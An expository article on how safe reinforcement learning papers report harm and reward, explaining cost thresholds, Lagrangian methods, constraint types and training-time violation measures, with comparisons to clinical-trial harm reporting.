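# Reporting safety results when a learning method claims to be both safer and better at its task

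## What a claim of more safety and more reward consists of

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn a task by trial and error while keeping dangerous behaviour within a limit, during learning and afterwards. Most of the work is done in simulators and is intended for robots, vehicles and power grids, though some researchers apply the same methods to language models. A typical paper proposes a new learning method, compares it with older ones and concludes that it breaks fewer safety constraints and also does the task better. That conclusion combines a measurement of safety with a measurement of task performance, and papers can combine the two in several ways that sound alike in an abstract.

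### A robot, its goals and its hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments. One of its robots, Point, is enough to explain the vocabulary. Point moves on a flat floor, with one motor for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. The floor has a goal circle, and when the robot enters it, the simulator places a new goal elsewhere. Other circles mark hazards. They aren't solid, so the robot can drive through them, and that is often the shortest way to the goal.

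At every time step, the robot reads its sensors and moves, and the simulator returns a number called the *reward*. Here the reward consists of a bonus for getting closer to the goal and another for reaching it. The *policy* is the rule that turns sensor readings into actions, in practice a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Reinforcement learning changes the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An *episode* lasts 1,000 steps, after which the simulator rearranges the floor. The *return* is the total reward over an episode.

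A separate number, the *cost*, measures unsafe behaviour. It is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 on every other step, so an episode cost of 40 means 40 steps in hazards. The designer also picks a *cost threshold*, d, for the average episode. Ray and colleagues set d at 25 throughout, which allows the robot to spend 2.5% of its time in hazards. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a much faster benchmark of the same kind, also sets d at 25.

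Training results depend partly on chance, because random numbers set the network's starting weights, the floor layouts and the actions that the robot tries. Researchers therefore repeat the whole training run several times and call each repetition a *seed*, after the number that starts the random number generator. Ray and colleagues used three seeds per environment, and Tomilin and colleagues used ten. The *final policy* is the robot's behaviour when training ends. In CRAX, each run lasted 500 million steps, and the main results describe the final policy over 128 further episodes. Such results exclude hazards that the robot crossed during training.

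Tomilin and colleagues also drew the paths of two trained robots over one episode each. The first, trained on reward alone, cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. The second, trained with a method that switches to reducing cost whenever the estimated cost is over the threshold, drove around most of the hazards and reached 31.

### The constrained problem

The standard way to state what the second robot should learn is the *constrained Markov decision process*. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) Let rₜ and cₜ be the reward and cost at step t, and let E stand for the average over many episodes. A policy π then has an expected return R(π) = E[Σ rₜ] and an expected episode cost C(π) = E[Σ cₜ], and the problem is:

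**maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d**

The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average episode cost is at most d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, with several costs that each have their own threshold and a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. Experimenters often drop the discount when they report results. Tomilin and colleagues, for instance, define the problem with discounted sums but publish plain totals, so the reported quantity differs slightly from the one in the definition. An average over episodes is only one form of constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms, some of which forbid any unsafe step.

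Because the constraint applies to an average, an unsafe event is not necessarily a *constraint violation*. If the robot spends 250 steps in hazards in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine, its average cost is 25, which satisfies the constraint. Authors use "violation" for both, so readers have to check which one a paper counted.

Once a policy meets the threshold, lowering its cost further also does not improve its rank under the formula. A policy with a return of 20 and a cost of 24 beats one with a return of 19 and a cost of 2. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is true of a load limit on a bridge but harder to believe of a count of collisions. For harm during training, they themselves prefer a measure that includes every unsafe step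 over one that includes only the excess above the threshold.

### How a Lagrangian method works

The obvious way to teach caution is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues explain why this disappoints: with too small a penalty the robot learns unsafe behaviour, with too large a one it may learn nothing, and no formula gives the right size in advance. A *Lagrangian method* adjusts the penalty during training instead. It maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of one unit of cost. After each batch of experience the algorithm measures the average episode cost and updates the price by a rule that OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives as

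**new λ = max(λ + η(C(π) − d), 0)**

where η is a small step size. With η = 0.01 and d = 25, a measured cost of 65 raises λ by 0.4. If the cost then falls to 15, λ drops by 0.1. The price climbs for as long as the robot is over the limit and sinks again once it is under.

The correction comes late because λ responds to costs that the robot has already incurred. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that with this delay, cost oscillates and overshoots the threshold during training. Their remedy, borrowed from control engineering, makes λ respond to the current size of the excess and its rate of change as well as its accumulated history. Researchers are still proposing new update rules, as in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but none has been shown to be best overall. Spoor, Serra-Gómez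 and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared two popular rules on eight tasks and found that neither was consistently better and that the ranking depended on the threshold.

Most comparisons also include a method with no constraint, usually *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores cost. Adding the multiplier to PPO gives PPO-Lagrangian. PPO's return is roughly what a robot can earn if it disregards safety, and Ray and colleagues express every other method's results as fractions of PPO's. Averaged over their 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian came close to meeting the threshold, exceeding it by only 2.6% as much as PPO did, and earned 24% of PPO's return.

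A claim that a method is both safer and better is meaningful only when both comparisons are with the same method. With two reference methods in the table, the claim can instead compare safety with one and reward with the other. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), another method in the same experiment, earned 78% of PPO's return and incurred about 65% of PPO's cost per training step. CPO was therefore safer than PPO, and it also earned more than PPO-Lagrangian. Yet CPO failed the constraint in almost every environment, with an average excess that was 59% of PPO's, and the experiment's ranking rule places any agent that fails the constraint below every agent that meets it.

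### Four claims in one sentence

Even against a single rival, "safer and better" can stand for four different findings.

| Claim | What the authors must show about reward | What they must show about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Less harm at equal reward | At most a stated margin below the rival | Lower than the rival's |
| More reward at equal harm | Higher than the rival's | At most a stated margin above the rival |
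| Less harm and more reward | Higher than the rival's | Lower than the rival's, on the same tasks |
| More reward within the threshold | Higher than the rival's | Average cost at or below d, whatever the rival's cost |

**Less harm at equal reward.** The careful robot in CRAX reached 31 goals against 33, a loss of 6%. Whether that counts as equal depends on how much loss a user would accept, and researchers should fix that figure before they see the results. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) doesn't set one. It reports that in a quadrotor task and an air-hockey task, an unconstrained method performed better because it still broke the constraints at the end of training. The next sentence describes the new method as safe throughout training, with "similar final performance". Both statements can be true, but to reconcile them a reader needs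 to know how large a gap counts as similar.

An abstract may also leave out the reward result. The abstract of *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method cuts safety violations by up to 74%, the size of constraint violations by 89% and average costs by 67%, but it gives no figure for return. A robot that stands still would cut its costs by 100%, so cost reductions alone don't show how well a method does its task.

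**More reward at equal harm.** This claim needs a margin for how much extra harm still counts as equal, which is harder to defend than a margin on reward. Unsafe events are rare in a well-trained system, so a small experiment will often find no clear difference between two methods even when one is twice as dangerous. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equally safe. A change that increases reward may also increase harm. *Directional Constraints* reports that freer exploration gave an air-hockey robot faster, more precise shots and a higher success rate, but adds that the faster motion may cause small violations.

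**Less harm and more reward.** Ray and colleagues defined success on Safety Gym as improving return and reducing harm during training at the same time, with a final policy that also satisfies the constraint. They use a looser standard to rank two methods that both meet the threshold. One *dominates* the other if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one, so a method that only ties on reward can still dominate if it does less harm.

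A paper that tests many tasks can easily build the strong claim out of weaker ones. *Directional Constraints* reports in its summary that final performance improved in all tasks while constraint violations were "generally reduced across tasks or at least comparable, except during the first epochs" (an epoch is a fixed block of training). So the method achieved more reward with less harm on some tasks and more reward with roughly equal harm on others, and the safety improvement was absent early in training. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe methods over eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and found that none dominated across tasks. PPO-Lagrangian stayed under the threshold in 96% of the 24 settings but had the highest return among the safe methods in only two. Another method, P3O, had the highest return in eight and stayed under the threshold in 71%.

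A method can claim **more reward within the threshold**, meaning that it earns more reward than its rivals while keeping its cost within the limit. This claim matches the goal of the constrained problem, but it is also the one most likely to mislead an outsider, because the winning method may be the more dangerous one. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports a method that met the thresholds on every task, and criticises rivals that confine the robot to an estimated safe region as overly conservative, with low rewards and low costs. If the robot is a vehicle, its passengers might prefer the lower costs. The finding is legitimate if the threshold marks a level of harm that people have reason to accept. If the threshold is a convention, like the 25 carried over from Safety Gym to CRAX, "safe" means only that the method's cost was within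 that number.

The threshold can also be too lenient to matter. In two of the 24 CRAX settings, plain PPO, which does not account for cost, had the highest return of any method under the threshold. Staying under the threshold in such a setting shows very little about a safe method, because it did not require giving up any return.

### Clinical trials as a comparison

Medicine has argued over claims of this kind for much longer. In a *randomised clinical trial*, researchers randomly assign participants to two or more groups, give one group the treatment under test and another a placebo or an existing treatment, and compare the outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain is evidence that the treatment caused it. Before the trial, the researchers choose a primary outcome, usually the benefit they hope for, and use it to calculate how many participants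 they need. Harms are normally secondary outcomes.

The basic unit of harm in a clinical trial is the *adverse event*. ACRP, an association of clinical researchers, quotes the definition from the international guideline on good clinical practice in its glossary entry *Adverse Event (AE)*: any unfavourable medical occurrence in a participant, whether or not the treatment caused it. *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022) explains that an event researchers attribute to the treatment is called an *adverse reaction*. Trial staff can therefore record an event before they agree on its cause.

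CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a guideline on what a published trial report should contain. It first appeared in 1996. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), has 30 checklist items and a diagram that tracks participants through the trial. It governs reporting only and comes with a warning against using it to grade a trial's quality. The 2001 checklist had only one item on harms, according to *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, and a separate extension followed in 2004, after evidence had accumulated that trial reports covered harms poorly. The 2025 checklist asks for objectives on both benefits and harms, how researchers defined and assessed harms, and all harms in each group.

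Clinical researchers also have names for the distinctions in the table above. A *superiority* trial aims to show that a treatment is better than its comparator, a *non-inferiority* trial that it is not worse by more than a set margin, and an *equivalence* trial that the two differ by no more than a set margin in either direction. The companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), asks authors to declare which type of trial they intended. In these terms, a claim of less harm at equal reward is a claim of superiority on harm and non-inferiority on reward.

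The comparison is useful because medicine also tests interventions chosen for their benefits, with harms as a second set of outcomes. A trial large enough to detect the benefit may be too small to detect the harm, and the researchers have more reason to write about the benefit. The comparison is imperfect because a simulator can log every unsafe step automatically, whereas a doctor has to notice a symptom or ask about it, and because rerunning a simulation puts no patient at risk. The incentives also differ. The inventor of a safe learning method presents low harm as one of its advantages, so is probably more likely to report flattering measures of harm than to leave harm out.

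Hopewell and colleagues prefer the word "harms" to "safety" because it better reflects the negative effects of a treatment. They also point out that the same event can be used to assess harm in one trial and benefit in another. A heart attack is a possible harm in a trial of anti-inflammatory drugs for arthritis, while preventing heart attacks is the benefit being tested in a trial of aspirin for people with cardiovascular risk factors.

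## How unsafe events are turned into a cost figure

A results table usually gives a method's harm as one number, such as an average episode cost of 20. To produce it, software checks the robot's behaviour against a rule at every step, gives each breach a weight, combines the different kinds of breach, adds up the costs of an episode and averages over episodes. Each operation discards information about what the robot did, and sometimes a reader would need that information to judge the danger.

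### From one event to a number

Suppose Point, the Safety Gym robot, crosses a circular hazard on its way to a goal. It spends eight steps inside the circle, and during three of them it also touches a vase, a small block that represents a fragile object.

An event adds to the cost only if the task designer listed it as unsafe, so a cost of zero means only that no listed event happened. Ray and colleagues built five kinds of things to avoid into Safety Gym: hazards, vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. But not every task counts contact with all the objects it contains. At Level 1, the easier of the two levels with hazards, the Goal task includes a vase that the robot can hit without adding to the cost, and the Push task has a pillar with the same exemption. The vase is still exempt in Safety-Gymnasium, the benchmark's maintained successor, according to its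 *Goal* documentation. In the CRAX version of Push, the robot has to push a block to a goal, and Tomilin and colleagues count only the robot's own contact with hazards, so the block can pass through them without adding to the cost. If the hazards were holes in the floor and the block were a hospital bed, that rule would miss the main danger.

Safety Gym gives every unsafe step the same weight, a cost of 1, so eight steps in a hazard cost 8 whether the robot grazed the edge or drove through the middle. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends such either-or costs because the designer only has to say which events count. But they don't reflect severity, so a light tap on a gremlin costs as much as a crash.

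CRAX keeps some of that information by grading several of its costs. For a round hazard that the robot can drive through, the cost at each step is

**c = w · max(0, 1 − distance from the centre / radius)**

where w is a weight. With w = 1, the robot pays 1 at the centre, 0.5 halfway out and nothing at the edge. In the Pathway task, where a two-legged robot has to place its feet between hazards, the corresponding term is squared, so shallow contact becomes cheaper still. Other CRAX costs remain either-or, such as the charge for each step on which a forbidden foot touches the floor.

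Grading the cost changes how many unsafe steps the threshold allows. Again with weights of 1, a robot that stays nine tenths of the radius from a hazard's centre reaches a cost of 25 after 25 steps under an either-or cost, 250 under the graded cost and 2,500 under the squared one. Tomilin and colleagues nevertheless use d = 25 for all eight tasks. Even among either-or costs, the same number of steps can cover different lengths of time. A step lasts 0.008 seconds for CRAX's Point robot and 0.05 seconds for its six-legged Spider, so 25 unsafe steps last 0.2 seconds for Point and 1.25 seconds for Spider. Counting steps also fails to separate frequency from duration, since one contact that lasts eight steps adds the same cost as eight separate contacts of one step each.

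The simulator then combines the different kinds of event. Safety Gym produces one or more signals for each kind. For vases alone, the source code of ALF, a reinforcement learning library that works with Safety Gym, lists contact, displacement and velocity signals. The overall cost is either the sum of all the signals or a single 1 whenever any of them is active. If contact is the only vase signal counted, Point's detour has a cost of 11 under the first rule and 8 under the second. A comment in ALF's code describes the overall cost as a sum, but Ray and colleagues used the single 1 in their experiments. Under their rule, hitting a vase while already in a hazard does not increase the cost.

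Under either rule, a reader who sees only the overall cost cannot tell eight steps in a hazard from eight steps of hitting a gremlin. Clinical trials lose similar detail when they group different adverse events under one heading. The constrained problem allows a separate threshold for each kind of event, but Ray and colleagues used one threshold for all of them combined. A new method can therefore hit more gremlins and still appear safer in the table because it spends fewer steps in hazards.

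An episode's total cost doesn't show when unsafe events happened or how long the agent was exposed to them. Safety Gym episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their totals are comparable. In CRAX, an episode ends early if a walking robot falls over. A humanoid that falls at once can't break the speed limit afterwards, and the cost formula for that task doesn't count the fall. Only Pathway adds a cost for falling. A low total can therefore come from a short episode, so readers also need the episode length or the cost per step.

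Finally, researchers average the totals over episodes, and usually over seeds as well. Readers can't tell from the average how much episodes differed or whether any rare disasters occurred.

### Two policies with the same average

Suppose two policies act in an environment with 1,000-step episodes, either-or costs and a cost threshold of d = 25. Policy A has a cost of 20 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 49 episodes out of 50 and a cost of 1,000 in the other, because it spends that whole episode in hazards. B's average cost is 1,000 / 50 = 20, the same as A's, so both meet the threshold.

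A's cost never exceeds 25 in an episode, while B's does in 2% of episodes. The mean cost of the worst 2% of episodes is 20 for A and 1,000 for B. But B looks better when measured by the share of episodes without an unsafe step, which is 98% for B and zero for A. Which policy is more dangerous depends on what a unit of cost stands for. If every unsafe step is a collision with a person, A hurts someone in every episode and B in one out of 50. If the hazard is a radiation source that does no damage in 20 steps but is fatal in 1,000, only B causes harm.

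A policy can exceed a cost of 25 in nearly every episode and still meet a limit of 25 on average cost. For example, a policy that has a cost of 26 in 96 of 100 episodes and 0 in the other four averages 24.96.

Real results also spread unevenly over episodes. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, presented a method that aims for no unsafe steps at all, and they published both the average cost and the share of episodes with zero cost. In a task where a car-like robot pushes a box, their method had an average cost of 14, comfortably under the usual threshold of 25. But 29% of its episodes contained at least one unsafe step, which works out at about 48 unsafe steps in each of those episodes. In another task, their method and TRPO-Lagrangian, a close relative of PPO-Lagrangian, had almost the same average cost, 18 and 17. The first completed 68% of its episodes without an unsafe step and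 the second 79%. TRPO-Lagrangian's unsafe episodes were therefore rarer but worse, with a cost of roughly 81 each against 56. (These per-episode figures are approximate, because the published numbers are averages over five seeds.)

### The kinds of constraint and the claims they support

Researchers who care about such differences can put a different condition on the policy. Write Z = Σ cₜ for the total cost of one episode. The constrained problem defined earlier limits its average, the **expected cumulative cost**:

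**E[Z] ≤ d**

A limit d on expected cumulative cost supports the claim that the policy incurs at most d units of cost per episode on average. This suits harms that add up and are tolerable up to some total, such as gearbox wear or battery use. Wachi and colleagues say this kind of limit is popular because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so an algorithm can combine the two in one sum, as Lagrangian methods do.

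A **chance constraint** limits how often something bad happens:

**P(Z > k) ≤ δ**

Here k is the highest acceptable cost for one episode, and δ is the largest acceptable share of episodes that exceed it. With k = 25 and δ = 0.01, at most one episode in 100 may have a cost above 25. With k = 0, the condition limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step.

Chance constraints are hard to optimise directly, and Wachi and colleagues describe a common way round the difficulty. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't be higher than the sum of the probabilities for each step, and that sum equals the expected number of unsafe steps. Hence

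**P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]**

An engineer who wants the probability to be at most 1% can therefore limit the average count to 0.01. The conventional threshold, d = 25, allows an average of 25 unsafe steps, and the inequality then shows only that the probability is at most 25, which is true of every probability. A policy can meet that threshold and still have unsafe events in every episode.

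A chance constraint ignores how far an episode goes over the limit. An episode with a cost of 26 and one with a cost of 1,000 count the same. **Conditional value at risk** (CVaR), a measure also common in finance, takes the size into account by averaging over the worst fraction α of episodes:

**CVaR_α(Z) = mean of Z over the worst fraction α of episodes ≤ d**

This supports the claim that the mean cost of the worst 2% of episodes is at most d. It also implies two of the weaker claims. The mean cost of all episodes is at most d, because it can't be higher than the mean of the worst 2%. And no more than 2% of episodes can exceed d, because otherwise all of the worst 2% would exceed it, and so would their mean. CVaR can depend heavily on the choice of α. Policy B has a CVaR of 1,000 for the worst 2% of episodes but 200 for the worst 10%, because the larger group includes many episodes with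 no cost.

Some tasks call for a limit at each moment instead of a limit on the total. A **per-state constraint** requires that in every state s, averaged over the actions a that the policy might choose there, the immediate cost stays within a limit:

**E[c(s, a)] ≤ d for every state s**

This condition supports the claim that the policy's next move is not too risky on average in any situation. Both A and B fail any limit below 1 if their hazards are large enough, because a robot in the middle of a large hazard incurs a cost of 1 whatever it does next. Wachi and colleagues describe a similar-sounding condition that limits the expected cost at each *time step*. B would meet that condition with a limit of 0.025, because only one episode in 50 is unsafe at any given step. A claim of safety "at every step" can therefore rest on an average over episodes.

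The strictest conditions allow no exceptions. An **almost-sure constraint** requires a limit to hold with probability 1, and setting that limit to zero gives a **zero-violation constraint**:

**P(Z ≤ d) = 1**, or in the strictest case **P(Z = 0) = 1**

The first supports the claim that no episode costs more than d, and the second supports the claim that the policy never causes any of the listed unsafe events. One way to pursue the first is to give the robot a balance that starts at d and falls with each cost, and that the robot must keep from dropping below zero. Tomilin and colleagues tested a method of this kind, PPOSauté, and found that it met even the weaker limit on average cost in only 25% of their 24 settings. Designing a method for a constraint is therefore no evidence that the trained policy satisfies it.

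The two example policies show how much the verdict depends on the condition:

| Condition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 20: passes | 20: passes |
| At most 1% of episodes above 25 | 0%: passes | 2%: fails |
| Mean of the worst 2% of episodes at most 25 | 20: passes | 1,000: fails |
| No episode above 25 | passes | fails |
| At most 5% of episodes with any unsafe step | 100%: fails | 2%: passes |
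| No unsafe step in any episode | fails | fails |

Most benchmark papers test only the first condition, and Tomilin and colleagues say theirs does too. Wachi and colleagues note that the strict conditions usually give more safety and less reward, and recommend choosing according to the application. Wagner and colleagues accept a positive threshold for things like battery use, but argue that no amount of violation is acceptable where a violation means catastrophe. In their view, using a threshold such as 25 confuses the definition of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. When they retrained the rival methods with a threshold of 15 instead of zero, the rivals became much less safe on the easier tasks without gaining much more reward.

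Thresholds of zero are uncommon for a practical reason. In the Lagrangian update described earlier, the multiplier on cost falls only when the measured cost is below the threshold. Cost cannot be negative, so with d = 0 the multiplier can rise but never fall, and the robot may become too cautious to do its task. A zero threshold also did not eliminate violations. In the box-pushing task, CPO was the safest of the 11 methods that Wagner and colleagues compared, but only 93% of its episodes were free of unsafe steps, and its return was negative. Their argument is convincing for collisions with people, but a paper that sets the threshold to zero still has to report how often the policy failed.

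### When the cost signal itself is wrong

In the examples so far, the simulator could detect exactly when the robot was in a hazard. Outside a simulator, a rule for what counts as unsafe may be hard to write down. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be acceptable at low speed to avoid a pothole but not at high speed on a clear road. No fixed penalty per second outside the lane would be right in both cases, but a person watching could still judge whether the drive as a whole was acceptable.

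Their method learns a cost from such verdicts. A neural network processes a run step by step and estimates the probability that the run is still acceptable. A step that halves this probability, say from 0.90 to 0.45, has a cost of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. A step that leaves it unchanged has zero cost. The costs of a run add up to −ln p, where p is the final probability, so limiting their average to −ln(0.9), about 0.105, keeps the average estimated probability of an acceptable run at 90% or more. The learning algorithm can then treat the problem as an ordinary limit on expected cost.

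To test this, Low and colleagues used simulators in which they knew the true cost, and gave the method only error-free labels that said whether a run, or the first part of one, had stayed within a total cost of 25. On all 12 tasks, the average true cost of the trained policies was below 25. In a further experiment on four tasks, with 1,000 labelled runs, they flipped some labels at random. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average true cost was 18.0 with clean labels, but it went over 25 with 5% of them wrong (33.9), 10% wrong (27.3) and 20% wrong (49.0). The results varied a lot between seeds, which probably explains why 10% looks better than 5%. The other three tasks stayed under 25 with up to 10% of the labels wrong, and at 20% two of them went slightly over.

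The researchers could see this because they had the true cost to check against. The learned cost is a poor substitute for that check, because training pushes the policy towards behaviour that the network rates as acceptable, including behaviour that it rates wrongly. A team that has only the learned cost can find such errors only through an independent measurement. Low and colleagues made one on a small scale with a human annotator, who labelled 100 runs per seed according to whether a simulated two-legged runner fell within 150 steps. The annotator later judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. The new method avoided a fall in 66.7% of runs, against 50.0% and 33.3% for two alternatives. This ranking is tentative, because there were three seeds and results differed widely between them.

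Random mistakes are also the mildest kind of labelling error. Low and colleagues assume that the labelling standard stays reasonably consistent, but warn that it may drift, for instance as operators become stricter. Two policies with the same share of accepted runs may then have met different standards. The method also assumes that a violation can't be undone later in the run, which fits a collision better than briefly leaving a lane.

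These difficulties bear on an old objection to the whole approach. Critics argue that designers who can't be trusted to write a correct reward function will do no better with a cost function, so a constraint only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour. Ray and colleagues replied in the Safety Gym paper that costs don't have to be written by hand, because the techniques for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs as well. They also conjectured that separating what the robot should do from what it must not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and to reuse. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever product the robot is assembling, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another.

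The first part of the answer has held up, since *TraCeS* learns usable costs from simple verdicts. The second was a conjecture when they published it. Their experiments used hand-written costs, and they listed transfer between tasks as future work. Separating the cost from the reward clearly helps reporting, because readers can inspect each one instead of guessing at a mixture. But the objection was about costs that are wrong, and neither learning the cost nor separating it from the reward rules those out. A rule against striking people carries over from one assembly line to the next only if the sensor or annotator that detects a strike works equally well on both.

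## Counting the harm done during training

Even with an accurate cost signal, a table of results for final policies shows only how a system behaves after training. A robot may have crossed thousands of hazards before then. Researchers count this harm in several ways, and two of the measures can rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

### How a harmful run produces a safe policy

A robot that learns by trial and error usually finds out which actions are unsafe by trying them. Tomilin and colleagues use this to explain why every constrained method whose training they analysed went noticeably over the cost threshold on two navigation tasks in CRAX.

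Lagrangian methods also react late, and the multiplier that penalizes unsafe behavior often starts close to zero. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) started PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier at 0.001, so at first the robot learned almost as if there were no penalty. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) argue that violations during training are inevitable if the multiplier starts below its ideal value.

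They measured the effect as the **share of training policies that satisfy the constraint**. A learning algorithm replaces its policy after every batch of episodes, so one run produces many policies. In their simpler task, a simulated robot moved around five obstacles and went through 1,500 policies. A Lagrangian method met the constraint with 27% of its policies when its multiplier started at 0, and with 85% when it started at 4. Their own method, which chooses each update so that the next policy should still meet the constraint, reached 99.96%. In a second task, the robot steered like a wheeled vehicle and typically began with an unsafe policy. The shares for that task were 2%, 83% and 99.83%, in the same order.

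This share is easy to understand, but a policy slightly over the limit lowers it as much as one far over. Its value as a measure of safety also depends on the constraint. By Mestres and colleagues' formula, a policy that met the constraint in the first task was guaranteed to avoid the obstacles in only about half of its episodes, at least. With the looser setting in the second task, the formula guarantees nothing. The policies may have done much better, but the percentages don't show whether they did.

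A safe result can also come from a filter that researchers add after training. *MC-CPO* (2026) describes simulated tutoring systems that learn from a reward for student engagement. When the constraints were not enforced, the tutor earned almost the maximum return and broke them in nearly every episode. A second version had a filter that blocked unsafe choices only during evaluation. Its training was exactly as harmful as the unconstrained tutor's, but readers could not have learned this from the evaluation alone.

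### Two methods over ten million steps

Suppose methods X and Y each train for 10 million steps, divided into 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Each step has a cost of 0 or 1, and the threshold is d = 25. X has an average episode cost of 100 for the first fifth of training and 20 after that. Y has an average episode cost of 24 throughout.

A table of final policies would list a cost of 20 for X and 24 for Y, so at equal return X would look like the better method. The training runs compare differently:

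**X: 2,000 × 100 + 8,000 × 20 = 360,000 unsafe steps**

**Y: 10,000 × 24 = 240,000 unsafe steps**

X could still make up for this once it is in use. Its final policy takes four fewer unsafe steps per episode, so the two totals would be equal after 30,000 further episodes, three times the length of training. A company running the policy on a thousand robots would reach that point after 30 episodes on each, but a laboratory with one robot might never reach it. Which method does less harm overall therefore depends on how many episodes the final policy will run. Users can only work this out if the paper reports the training total as well as the final policy's unsafe steps per episode.

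### Counting all cost or only the excess

Before 2019, some authors compared methods by looking at the cost curves for spikes, while others counted how often the robot entered a forbidden state. Ray and colleagues proposed a standard measure in the Safety Gym paper, the **cost rate**:

**cost rate = all cost incurred in training / number of training steps**

X has a cost rate of 0.036 and Y has a cost rate of 0.024. Multiplying each rate by the episode length gives the average episode cost over all of training, which is 36 for X and 24 for Y. A reader can compare these averages directly with the threshold of 25.

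Ray and colleagues called the use of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" because it includes cost that the constraint permits. Their main argument for it is that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. They add that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk, so a measure of harm should not ignore cost below the threshold. This reasoning is convincing for collisions but weaker for something like battery use.

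They also conceded two weaknesses of the cost rate. A run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one, though the swings are clearly undesirable. A much longer run can also "average away" a bad start. If X trained for 100 million steps and kept its cost at 20 after the same bad start, its cost rate would fall to 0.0216, lower than Y's after 10 million steps, even though X would have caused nine times as many unsafe steps as Y.

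Tomilin and colleagues count only the excess. Let Ĉ(t) be the average episode cost that they measure after t training steps, and let training run from T₀ to T₁. The **cumulative violation** is

**1 / (d(T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(Ĉ(t) − d, 0) dt**

It is the average amount by which the episode cost exceeded the threshold during training, as a fraction of the threshold. X exceeded the threshold of 25 by 75 for a fifth of the time, so it scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Y never exceeded it and scores 0. Time below the threshold counts as zero, so later good behaviour can't cancel out an earlier excess, although a longer run still dilutes it.

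Cumulative violation measures how far a method exceeded the threshold, so it can't distinguish between methods that stay within it. A method with an episode cost of 2 throughout training would score 0, the same as Y, despite taking a twelfth as many unsafe steps. The cost rate measures how much unsafe behaviour occurred, so a paper that claims less harm during training needs to report at least the cost rate.

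Zhang and colleagues define three measures over training. The violation rate is the share of training episodes in which the robot broke the constraint. The magnitude is the average excess over the limit in those episodes, and the third measure is the average cost of all episodes. The magnitude can rise even when training becomes safer. Suppose a method has 100 episodes that are 5 over the limit and 10 that are 100 over, for an average excess of about 14. Preventing all 100 mild violations leaves only the severe ones and raises the magnitude to 100.

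Whichever formula they use, researchers have to decide which episodes to count. Ray and colleagues wanted the measure to cover all of the robot's training experience, not only separate test episodes. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues calculate cumulative violation from the costs of policies they evaluated at intervals. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports that its method substantially reduces the number of safety violations, but all its results come from ten evaluation episodes after each training update. Such episodes show how a policy would behave if training stopped there. They don't include violations that occurred while the robot was gathering the experience it learned from, when its behaviour can be riskier if the algorithm adds random actions to explore.

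### Long stretches, recoveries and late starts

None of the measures so far shows whether unsafe steps came singly or all at once. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed one that does, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or **EMCC**. For each episode, they find the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode. They keep the largest value in each batch of episodes and average over batches:

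**EMCC = average over batches of [largest value in the batch of (longest unsafe stretch / episode length)]**

A 1,000-step episode with 100 consecutive unsafe steps has an EMCC of 0.1. If the same 100 steps are all separate, the EMCC is 0.001. The episode costs of X and Y are not enough to calculate EMCC, because X's early cost of 100 could have come from consecutive or separate steps. Eckel and colleagues calculated EMCC separately for each third of training, so that safe behavior at the end could not mask unsafe behavior at the start, and averaged over only the worst 10% of batches.

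On the hardest level of a small navigation task, CPO and a method called WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC's worst unsafe stretches were much longer. The two measures gave opposite rankings on a Safety-Gymnasium task, where SAC-Lagrangian had about twice TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate (0.33 versus 0.17) but a much lower EMCC in the middle third of training (0.26 versus 0.77).

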